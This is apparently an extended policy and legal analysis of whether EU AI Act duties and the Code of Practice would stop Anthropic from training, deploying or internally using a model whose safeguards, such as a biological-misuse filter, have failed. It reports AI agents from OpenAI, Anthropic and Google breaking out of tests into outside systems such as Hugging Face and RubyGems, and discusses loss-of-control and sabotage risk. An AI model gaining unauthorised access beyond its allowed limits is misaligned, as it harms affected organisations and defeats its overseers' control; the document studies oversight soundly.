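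If testers find the jailbreak only after release, the same commitments apply, but with looser timing. The discovery undermines Anthropic's reasons for proceeding, so it must run the full sequence again and update its Model Report. It must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The Code sets no deadline for this, and the updated report is due only "within a reasonable amount of time". Anthropic must give the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

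### How much room the vague words leave

Most disputes about the failed filter would depend on how five phrases are interpreted. None of them is quantified, and each can be read strictly or leniently.

| Wording | Open question | Demanding reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficiently robust" mitigations | Whom must the filter stop? | A patient, organised group | A casual user |
| An "appropriate" safety margin | How much doubt must Anthropic allow for? | Jailbreaks nobody has found yet | Only known jailbreaks |
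| Restrictions "as necessary" | How much access must it cut? | All access until the filter passes | Only access for unvetted users |
| Risks "soon" unacceptable | How far ahead must it look? | Six months or more | A few weeks |
| An update in "a reasonable amount of time" | How long may it take to revise its safety case? | Days | Until the next regular update |

Anthropic could not always choose the lenient reading. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a convenient measure that does not work is not appropriate. Signatories also agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of that purpose, and they recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment. These rules favour stricter readings, especially for biological weapons, where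 a single successful attack could do enormous harm.

In its report on Commitment 8, the European Commission considers both proportionality, which here means that a measure should go no further than the risk requires, and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect. If the AI Office applied both principles to "as necessary" in Measure 4.2, Anthropic could choose the mildest restriction that makes the risk acceptable. It would still have to choose some restriction, because otherwise the promise to "only proceed" when risks are acceptable would have no effect.

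The AI Office could narrow Anthropic's remaining discretion without rewriting the Code, since signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. The drafting chairs called for ongoing guidance of this kind in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text. An obvious first step would be to set a minimum standard for biological-misuse filters. Without one, Anthropic has considerable room to avoid finding a model's risks unacceptable, although it has little room to release the model once it has made that finding.

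## Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Anthropic decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, using tiers that it wrote and can change. The third premise is that someone else can overrule that decision.

Anthropic has revised similar criteria in its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023. Those revisions are the best available evidence of what the company does when its own criteria become hard to meet.

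### The RSP before version 3

Anthropic originally promised to pause if the safeguards for the next level of capability were not ready. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and deliberately left the later levels largely undefined.

The promise to pause always had an exception. GovAI recounts that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding.

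*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) presented version 2.0 as more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short of version 1. It finished one round of tests three days late, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 relaxed both of the rules Anthropic had missed, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed buffer.

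Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, of May 2025, dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. It said it made the change because the biological threat it was worried about depends on many people having access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft.

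The clearest case is from February 2026. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if that model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0. GovAI notes that only a much higher one remains and that Anthropic no longer commits to the affirmative case. The timing does not prove that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold, and the company had already promised to publish reports on sabotage risk for stronger models, but a regulator would want to ask about such a change.

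### What Anthropic promises in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels", which is close to Measure 4.2 of the Code. While version 2.2 was in force, Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code. Seven months later it dropped the voluntary promise from its own policy, although the Code still contains a commitment to stop.

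Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026, and its Appendix A makes delay depend on what competitors do:

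| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
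| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. A model meets it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

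A failed biological-weapons filter on a less capable model would therefore not trigger either commitment to delay. It would breach Anthropic's company plan to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not carry out such a plan.

Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the appendix does not cover. In November 2026 Amodei announced a delay to the next frontier model. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he could extend it if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory by January. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up some time for safety, although six weeks is short compared with an open-ended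 stop.

Anthropic's main new commitment in version 3 is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic estimates the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, and weighs benefits against risks. It may also argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. If it argues this while considering the industry's total risk high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and governments.

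The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public-benefit mission, must approve it too. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out significant information, or when the trust asks for it. Reviewers can publish criticism but cannot block a decision.

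GovAI's first reaction to version 3 was "rather negative". It worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies in turn. It also noted that Anthropic had moved protection against theft by states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. GovAI became more positive on closer reading, because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and would now have to explain its decisions, including those on some internal models. GovAI had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and it preferred honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep.

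The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said so. Both claims can be true, and both are reasons not to rely on a company's voluntary criteria as a constraint.

### Which document is the EU Framework

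Anthropic has not publicly named one document as its Framework under the Code, but its statements suggest that it is the Frontier Compliance Framework. When Anthropic published that document for California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, it said the document would also serve for "other regulatory requirements", and it repeats this on its voluntary commitments page. The announcement of version 3 names the EU's codes of practice among the requirements Anthropic addresses through public documents "including" the Frontier Compliance Framework. That wording allows for a separate EU document, and the AI Office may hold a fuller version than the public does.

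The RSP would be a poor substitute because it covers too few risks. GovAI points out that version 3 removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, although signatories have to assess all three risks. The Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, all four kinds of CBRN threat, sabotage and loss of control, and has a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. Anthropic's summary of the framework does not mention harmful manipulation, the remaining mandatory risk, so the company would need to cover it elsewhere or add it for the EU.

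The RSP also differs from the Code in how it handles the risks it does cover:

| | RSP, version 3.4 | The Code, Measures 1.1, 4.1 and 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Mostly in words, because Anthropic cannot yet specify which tests will decide | Measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached |
| Safeguards for stronger models | Company plans, with more ambitious measures as recommendations to the industry | Those the signatory itself would need at each tier |
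| Question to answer | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Are the model's risks acceptable, with a safety margin? |
| If the answer is no | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors, otherwise at Anthropic's discretion | Do not proceed until the answer changes |

Published comparisons of company policies with the Code are of limited help here. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's rules on safeguards, and a companion table on governance covers decisions about whether to proceed. Both tables date from November 2025 and use version 2.2 of the RSP, so they compare the Code with a promise that Anthropic has since withdrawn. They also rely on Anthropic's voluntary policy, whereas the AI Office would look at the document that Anthropic submitted.

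In 2026, GovAI compared the information in Risk Reports with what the Code expects in reports to the AI Office and found them broadly consistent. Anthropic can therefore probably reuse much of the evidence, but in a Risk Report it uses that evidence to answer a different question.

### Whether rivals' conduct can make a risk acceptable

Under the Code, a signatory decides whether the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Anthropic has two arguments for taking competitors into account in this decision.

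Anthropic could argue that the harm would happen anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model would add 0.7 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack on its own, but only 0.1 points if rivals already offered something similar. Anthropic could claim that its model causes only the 0.1-point increase. The Code gives this argument some support. Signatories may study the capabilities of other models on the market when they analyse a risk, and they need not apply the Code's security measures to a model that is weaker than one anybody can download.

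That exemption also weakens the argument, because it shows that the drafters included a comparison with other models in the security rules but left it out of the rules on accepting risk. If every developer counted only the risk its own model added, each could find that risk acceptable while the total became very dangerous. An official who read the chapter in light of its purpose, as signatories have agreed to do, would probably let a developer consider rivals' models when estimating a risk, but not accept the risk solely because of them.

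Anthropic's other argument is that the world is safer if a careful company stays at the frontier. This may be right, but the benefits of Anthropic's position do not reduce the risk from its model. Measure 4.1 sets no level at which a risk becomes acceptable, so a company could try to include such benefits in its criteria. It would then have to justify how those criteria "ensure" that each risk is acceptable, and safety research that Anthropic might do next year does not fix a biological filter that lets dangerous content through today.

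A policy that makes stopping depend on rivals' conduct therefore cannot meet Measure 4.2 by itself. Anthropic can still comply with both the Code and the RSP by stopping whenever the Code requires it, since the RSP never forbids stopping.

In the RSP, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. This creates a difficulty if Anthropic wants to proceed with such a model, because the Risk Report containing the admission would be public, and the AI Office could compare it with a Model Report in which Anthropic had found the same model's risks acceptable.

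### Limits on rewriting the Framework

Anthropic may revise its EU Framework at any time, and it needs nobody's permission. But Samwald and colleagues attached conditions in Measures 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4:

- Justification: the signatory must give reasons for its acceptance criteria, including the tiers.
- State of the art: the signatory must keep the Framework at least up to this standard.
- Changelog: every update needs a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why.
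- Access: the AI Office gets the Framework and each update, unredacted, within five business days of the company confirming them.
- Review: the signatory must assess the Framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework no longer works or that it is not following it.

In the review, the company assesses whether its measures suit the risks it expects over the next 12 months. It must also record every departure from the Framework since the last review, give the reasons, and plan how to prevent a repeat. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it listed its lapses under the first RSP. A company can weaken a rule as a result of the review, as Anthropic did after its own, but it would have to defend the weaker rule as adequate. Measure 1.4 does not mention the review itself, so the AI Office may have to ask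 for it.

These conditions stop Anthropic from quietly replacing an inconvenient threshold, because the AI Office would have the old version, the new version and the company's stated reason for the change.

The changelog is only as useful as the reasons it gives, though, and these can be short. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covered models that significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, although the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic explained the change in a single clause, saying the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". If it made the same change in its EU Framework, the AI Office could reasonably ask for the threat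 model, the evidence behind it, and a list of models covered by the old wording but not the new.

"State of the art" may be the most demanding condition, because it refers to a standard outside the company. Signatories accept that they will often have to use methods at least this advanced, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. If OpenAI or Google found a much better way to test biological filters, Anthropic would struggle to defend using an older method. But the phrase applies more naturally to methods than to levels of risk, and it would offer less protection if leading companies all loosened their policies together, as GovAI fears they might.

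A signatory must have confirmed its Framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. If this applies to the version that governs the release, the AI Office would normally have that version for at least five business days before the release. If it applies only to the original Framework, Anthropic could change a tier on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and send the update the following Monday. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the text does not rule out the second.

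### The objection from self-set criteria

Critics of this arrangement think that a company that sets its own standard and judges whether it has met it has accepted no real duty. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare between companies. GovAI made a similar complaint about version 3 of the RSP, under which Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

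Measure 4.2 makes the problem worse by giving Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it has reached a threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic dropped the pause partly because its old policy created the same incentive, since a declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a stop.

The evidence is often unclear enough that a company can give in to that temptation honestly. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results come in. Anthropic responded by applying the safeguards as a precaution. Another company with the same results, or Anthropic under more pressure, could choose the more convenient interpretation without lying.

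In the RSP, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. In June 2026 it went further and called for governments to have the authority to block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic therefore does not seem to think that developers' own judgement is enough.

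Anthropic writes the Framework but does not have the final say on whether it is good enough. Its risk tiers must be "appropriate" and measurable, and the company has to justify them to the AI Office. Most importantly, the duties in Article 55(1) apply whatever the Framework contains, so following a lenient Framework does not guarantee compliance.

The invented tier starts where a model doubles novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task. Suppose a model multiplies that rate by 2.15 once Anthropic has added the safety margin, and Anthropic moves the tier to 2.5 the week before release. The change could be sound science if Anthropic has a new study in which novices at that level still failed to produce anything dangerous. Without new evidence, the AI Office would see that Anthropic had raised the limit from 2 to 2.5 just before launching a model that scored 2.15, and an official could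 reject the justification without knowing the correct limit.

This reply works well against sudden or unexplained changes, and the third premise holds for them. It is weaker when Anthropic sets a lenient tier from the start, because there is no earlier, stricter version to compare it with. The AI Office could compare the tier with those of other signatories, but companies define their tiers in different terms. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, which would make such comparisons easier without requiring companies to make any particular choice.

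A company can use a template to include every element that Measure 1.1 requires and still set its risk thresholds in the wrong place. METR wrote its sample Framework mainly from the Code's safety chapter, but warns that the sample may not fully adhere to the Code and does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

The hardest case would be if Anthropic gradually loosened a tier, with a serious argument at each step and support from some independent experts. The AI Office has the legal standing to disagree, but to win the dispute it would need its own view of how much biological or cyber risk is too much, and the Code does not provide one.

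## Whether the duties cover training and internal use

The AI Office can dispute Anthropic's judgement of a risk only where EU law applies. The fourth premise is that it applies to whatever Anthropic would otherwise carry on doing, which might be a release, but might also be a training run or its own researchers' use of a new model. The relevant texts conflict:

| Text | Content | Does it reach training or internal use? |
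|---|---|---|
| The Code, Measure 4.2 | Proceed with development, release or use only if risks are acceptable | Yes, on its face |
| Article 2(1)(a) of the Act | The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market | Not by itself |
| Article 2(6) | Exempts models built and used solely for scientific research | No, for those models |
| Article 2(8) | Exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market | No, until then |
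| Recital 97 | Spares some purely internal uses | Sometimes |
| Article 52(1) | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | Yes, but only for notification |
| The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 | A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run | Yes, in the Commission's view |

The Code has the broadest wording, and its drafters plainly had internal use in mind. They listed the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, as Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A signatory's Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

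But the Code cannot create duties that the Act does not impose, so the answer has to come from the Act. That answer was in doubt long before anyone tried to enforce the rules. In April 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* that companies and lawyers were unsure how the Act applies during development.

### What counts as placing on the market

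The Act applies to an AI system when a company places it on the market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. Giving staff an unreleased model therefore does not expressly trigger the systemic-risk duties, which apply to models rather than systems.

Under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A release to a few selected customers in the EU would qualify. Internal use fits the definition less well, because the company is supplying the model to itself.

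Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and that nobody's rights are affected. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret its articles, but they cannot override the articles.

Both conditions have to be met. Anthropic would probably meet them if it used an unreleased model to tidy up meeting notes. It would fail the second if the model screened job applicants, and arguably the first if the model wrote most of the code behind the Claude application. Research on the next generation of models is harder to classify because Anthropic's future products depend on it, but no current product does.

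### The research exemptions

Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Anthropic builds its Claude models to sell them, so it could hardly use this exemption for a frontier model, even while only its researchers have access.

The exemption would fit some smaller models. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research from research aimed at products. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. The nearest equivalents in AI would be models trained to help researchers understand how neural networks compute, and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave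 so they can study the fault. Work to use chips more efficiently would count as product research.

Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison with chemicals has limits. CERN's particle collider is enormous but purely scientific, and the EU's data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific. But Article 2(6) exempts a model only if science is its sole purpose, and a general-purpose commercial model fails that test under any of these definitions.

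Article 2(8) is much more useful to Anthropic. It exempts any research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that this includes research aimed at products. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of questions and answers about the Act, also states that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

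The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, notes that the Act sets out procedures for such tests without defining real-world conditions in general terms. A hospital system that silently collects live patient data might count as a real-world test even if no doctor sees its output. The rules on these tests were written for planned trials with human participants and prior approval, so they fit poorly when a company tries to keep a model in a closed environment and fails.

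### When a model's lifecycle begins

Recitals 114 and 115 of the Act require providers to assess risks and protect a model "along the entire model lifecycle", as the law firm Freshfields explains. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the beginning of that lifecycle "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. These duties therefore cover pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data.

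In September 2026 the Commission repeated to Tech Policy Press that the duties run from the start of pre-training until a model is retired (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission's guidelines are not binding (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*), and they are hard to reconcile with its statement that development before release is exempt.

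The two positions are compatible if the duties take effect at release but also cover the model's earlier development. On this reading, the Act does not apply to a model in training, but once Anthropic places it on the EU market, the company must be able to show that it assessed and mitigated the risks from the first day of pre-training. This gives effect to both Article 2(8) and the word "development" in Article 55(1). The AI Office could penalise Anthropic for a careless training run only after the model's release, and could not stop the run while it was in progress.

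The notification duty is the best argument that the Act applies before a model is released. A company plans its computing power in advance, so the two-week deadline will usually start before training has finished, and often before it has begun. That timing would make little sense if the Act did not apply until release. Still, a duty to report a training run is much weaker than a duty to pause it. A company that never intended to bring the model to the EU could also deny being its "provider", because Article 3(3) defines a provider as a company that develops a model and places it on the market.

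The guidelines also treat further training of a model differently from a new pre-training run. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), whatever the original provider later builds on a large pre-training run counts as the same model, before or after release. If Anthropic released a Claude model in the EU and then trained it further to make it better at hacking, it would be developing a model already on the market, and Article 2(8) would no longer exempt the work. If it started a new pre-training run instead, it would begin a new lifecycle with a model not yet on the market, and would have a stronger claim to the exemption even though the new run would be a bigger step in capability.

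### The case for covering internal use

Pistillo argues that the Act already covers most internal use, though he calls it an open question. Companies can use their best models internally for a long time before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If the Act ignored that period, it would regulate some weaker systems while leaving out the models most able to cause harm.

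His main argument has three steps:

1. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs software around it and permission to act, for instance to run code. The model and its software together form an AI system.
2. A company that gives this system to its staff in the EU puts it into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service is treated as having placed the model on the market. The duties for models then apply.

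Pistillo also proposes a more ambitious reading, in which "placing on the market" includes a company's use of a model within its own business. An official EU guide to product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a "business related context", and the Commission's guidelines list use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market. He accepts that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, so a court might reject it.

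The three-step argument is better, but it depends on recital 97, which also excludes purely internal processes. A court that used the recital to bring internal models within the Act would have to apply the exclusion too. The Act would then cover Anthropic when it used an unreleased model to run a service for customers, but might not when it used the same model for early research.

The second step also requires use "in the Union", which Anthropic could avoid by restricting a new model to staff in the United States. Pistillo partly answers this with Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it. If staff in an EU office used research produced by a model in California, that might be enough. But this provision is also about systems, and Anthropic could keep the research in the United States too.

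Even if Pistillo is right about internal use, his argument does not bring training under the Act. He reads Article 2(8) as exempting work before any deployment, internal or external, and leaves open whether that includes all of pre-training and later refinement. The Commission's view of the lifecycle therefore extends the duties further than his does for a model still in training.

### The hacking incidents of summer 2026

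These questions became practical in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On 30 July, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had gained access to three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both developers had informed the Commission before going public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

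The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported a dispute over whether the office had the power to pursue the matter. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) covers both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during a test, and says the law's drafters never envisaged such escapes.

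An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official considers the Act enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

Scannell's argument fits the wording of the Act better. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to someone, and a company whose model breaks out of a test has not supplied it to anyone. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that he regards the Act as product legislation, and that under the EU's separate product liability rules a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori doubts that "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough for an AI company, and asks whether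 regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape.

The Commission has a stronger argument that does not depend on the escape. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Anthropic later released the model in the EU, the test would be part of its lifecycle, and loss of control is one of the risks every signatory must assess. If the model was already on sale there, Article 2(8) would not exempt the test. Euronews described the incidents as happening before the models reached the EU market, so the first case is more likely to apply.

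The Commission has already applied the Act to testing once. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report on the incident, as the Act required. A duty to report a testing incident is hard to reconcile with the view that the Act ignores testing altogether.

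The official's theory requires an effect on the EU market, so Anthropic may have a better defence under it than OpenAI. The Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations, so it apparently did not know in October. By early December it was still assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations as early as that month, or possibly in January.

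Even if the official's theory prevailed, it would do little to stop a company from scaling with a safeguard missing. A company that used a dangerous model behind weak barriers would face consequences only if the model escaped. If one in fifty such uses led to an escape that affected the EU, the AI Office's response would have to hurt the company more than fifty times as much as stopping would in order to deter it, even if the Office caught every escape. The theory gives Anthropic a good reason to improve the barriers around its tests, but a much weaker reason to delay training.

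### The pause of November 2026

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic was delaying its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (research to make AI more powerful). Amodei calls these actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards laws he would like to see. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the blog thezvi, quotes his proposals, which concern a federal bill in the United States.

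These steps correspond closely to training, release and internal use, so they show where EU law would have asked for the same thing.

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He does not mention EU law among the reasons.

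EU law would not have directly required this delay. Even in the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins when pre-training starts, and Anthropic had not started. The law could have had an indirect effect, because on that view the duty to secure the model applies from the first day of training. A company that knew its security was inadequate for the new model would have to fix it before starting. But Amodei describes security below the standard Anthropic now wants, and that standard may well be higher than the Act requires.

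If the same weak point would let someone steal the weights of models that Anthropic already sells in the EU, the Act would require Anthropic to repair it regardless of any new training run. Anthropic could repair it and keep training, so the duty would improve security without necessarily causing a delay.

Pausing general release is the step that EU law comes closest to requiring. If weak filters led Anthropic to find the risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 would rule out a general release in the EU, as with the failed biological-weapons filter. The duty to mitigate in Article 55(1) would support a similar result.

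That obligation applied to Anthropic in November only if the company had judged the risk unacceptable under its EU Framework, and it has not made its finding public. It may have judged the risk acceptable and decided to be more careful anyway. Amodei called the pause voluntary, which suggests the second, but a company can call a step voluntary even when the law would have required it later. The EU obligation would also have been narrower than the pause, because it concerns only the EU market.

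Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a model for capabilities research restricts internal use, where EU law is least clear. Under the narrow reading of the Act, no duty applies before release. Under Pistillo's reading, the Act would often cover using a new model to help build its successors, because that research aims at products, and Anthropic would have to assess and mitigate the risks. Neither reading would require a fixed waiting period.

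The Code would require Anthropic to find the risks of the model's "use" acceptable, however long that took. The fourteen-day wait includes about ten working days, half the time the Code's drafters suggest for most evaluations. It gives Anthropic's staff time to notice serious problems, but on its own it would be a weak basis for finding the risks acceptable. It also applies only to capabilities research, so other internal uses can begin sooner.

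In September, a Commission spokesperson responded to a question about Amodei's earlier call to slow down by saying that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That may be true for releases in the EU, but on training and internal use, Anthropic did more than the Commission clearly had the power to order.

### Release in the EU, release elsewhere and internal use

The law is clearest when Anthropic releases a model in the EU, through the Claude application or by selling access. All four duties in Article 55(1) then apply, with no research exemption, and the AI Office can ask how the company handled risks during training. If the biological-weapons filter is missing, the fourth premise holds.

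The duties for models fairly clearly do not apply to a model released only outside the EU, because it is not on the EU market. This is so even though a terrorist on another continent could use the model to plan an attack on Europe. The rule on output used in the EU might cover some systems built on the model, such as one that a New York bank uses to write reports for its Frankfurt branch, but it is a weak basis for duties on the model itself.

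The Code's commitment covers "use" by anyone and has no geographical limit, so releasing a model in the United States with a known gap in the filter would still break Anthropic's promise. But it would be hard to show that such a release infringed the Act. Anthropic could therefore respond to a strict AI Office by launching in the United States first and keeping the model out of Europe until the filter worked. That would cost it a few months of the model's European sales, much less than a complete stop would.

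Whether the duties apply is least clear when Anthropic trains a model and uses it only internally, and depends partly on its plans for the model. If Anthropic intends to release the model in the EU, the Commission considers the duties to apply from the start of pre-training, but an official has said that the Commission will not enforce them during testing. In practice, Anthropic would not have to answer for a missing safeguard until release. By then it might have used the model for months to build the next one, which a later recall could not undo.

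If Anthropic never releases the model, the AI Office would need something like Pistillo's argument to apply the duties, and would have to show that the use was in the EU and fell outside the exclusion for purely internal processes. Pistillo notes that California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models, so Anthropic already has a legal duty at this stage, though the AI Office can't enforce it.

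## What the AI Office can find out and order

The fifth premise is that, where EU duties apply, someone notices a missing safeguard and responds while a response is still useful. This depends almost entirely on the AI Office. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, but they cannot enforce these rules against Anthropic themselves.

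### How a missing safeguard would come to light

Most of what the AI Office knows about Anthropic's safeguards comes from Anthropic. If the biological-weapons filter had failed its last test, Anthropic would disclose this in an honest Model Report, but the report may arrive only on the day of release, and the detailed evidence up to three weeks later. Outside evaluators provide a partial check, but their findings are attached to the same report, so the AI Office receives them no sooner.

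Signatories must also report serious incidents. Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines for the first report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its parameters | 5 days |
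| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

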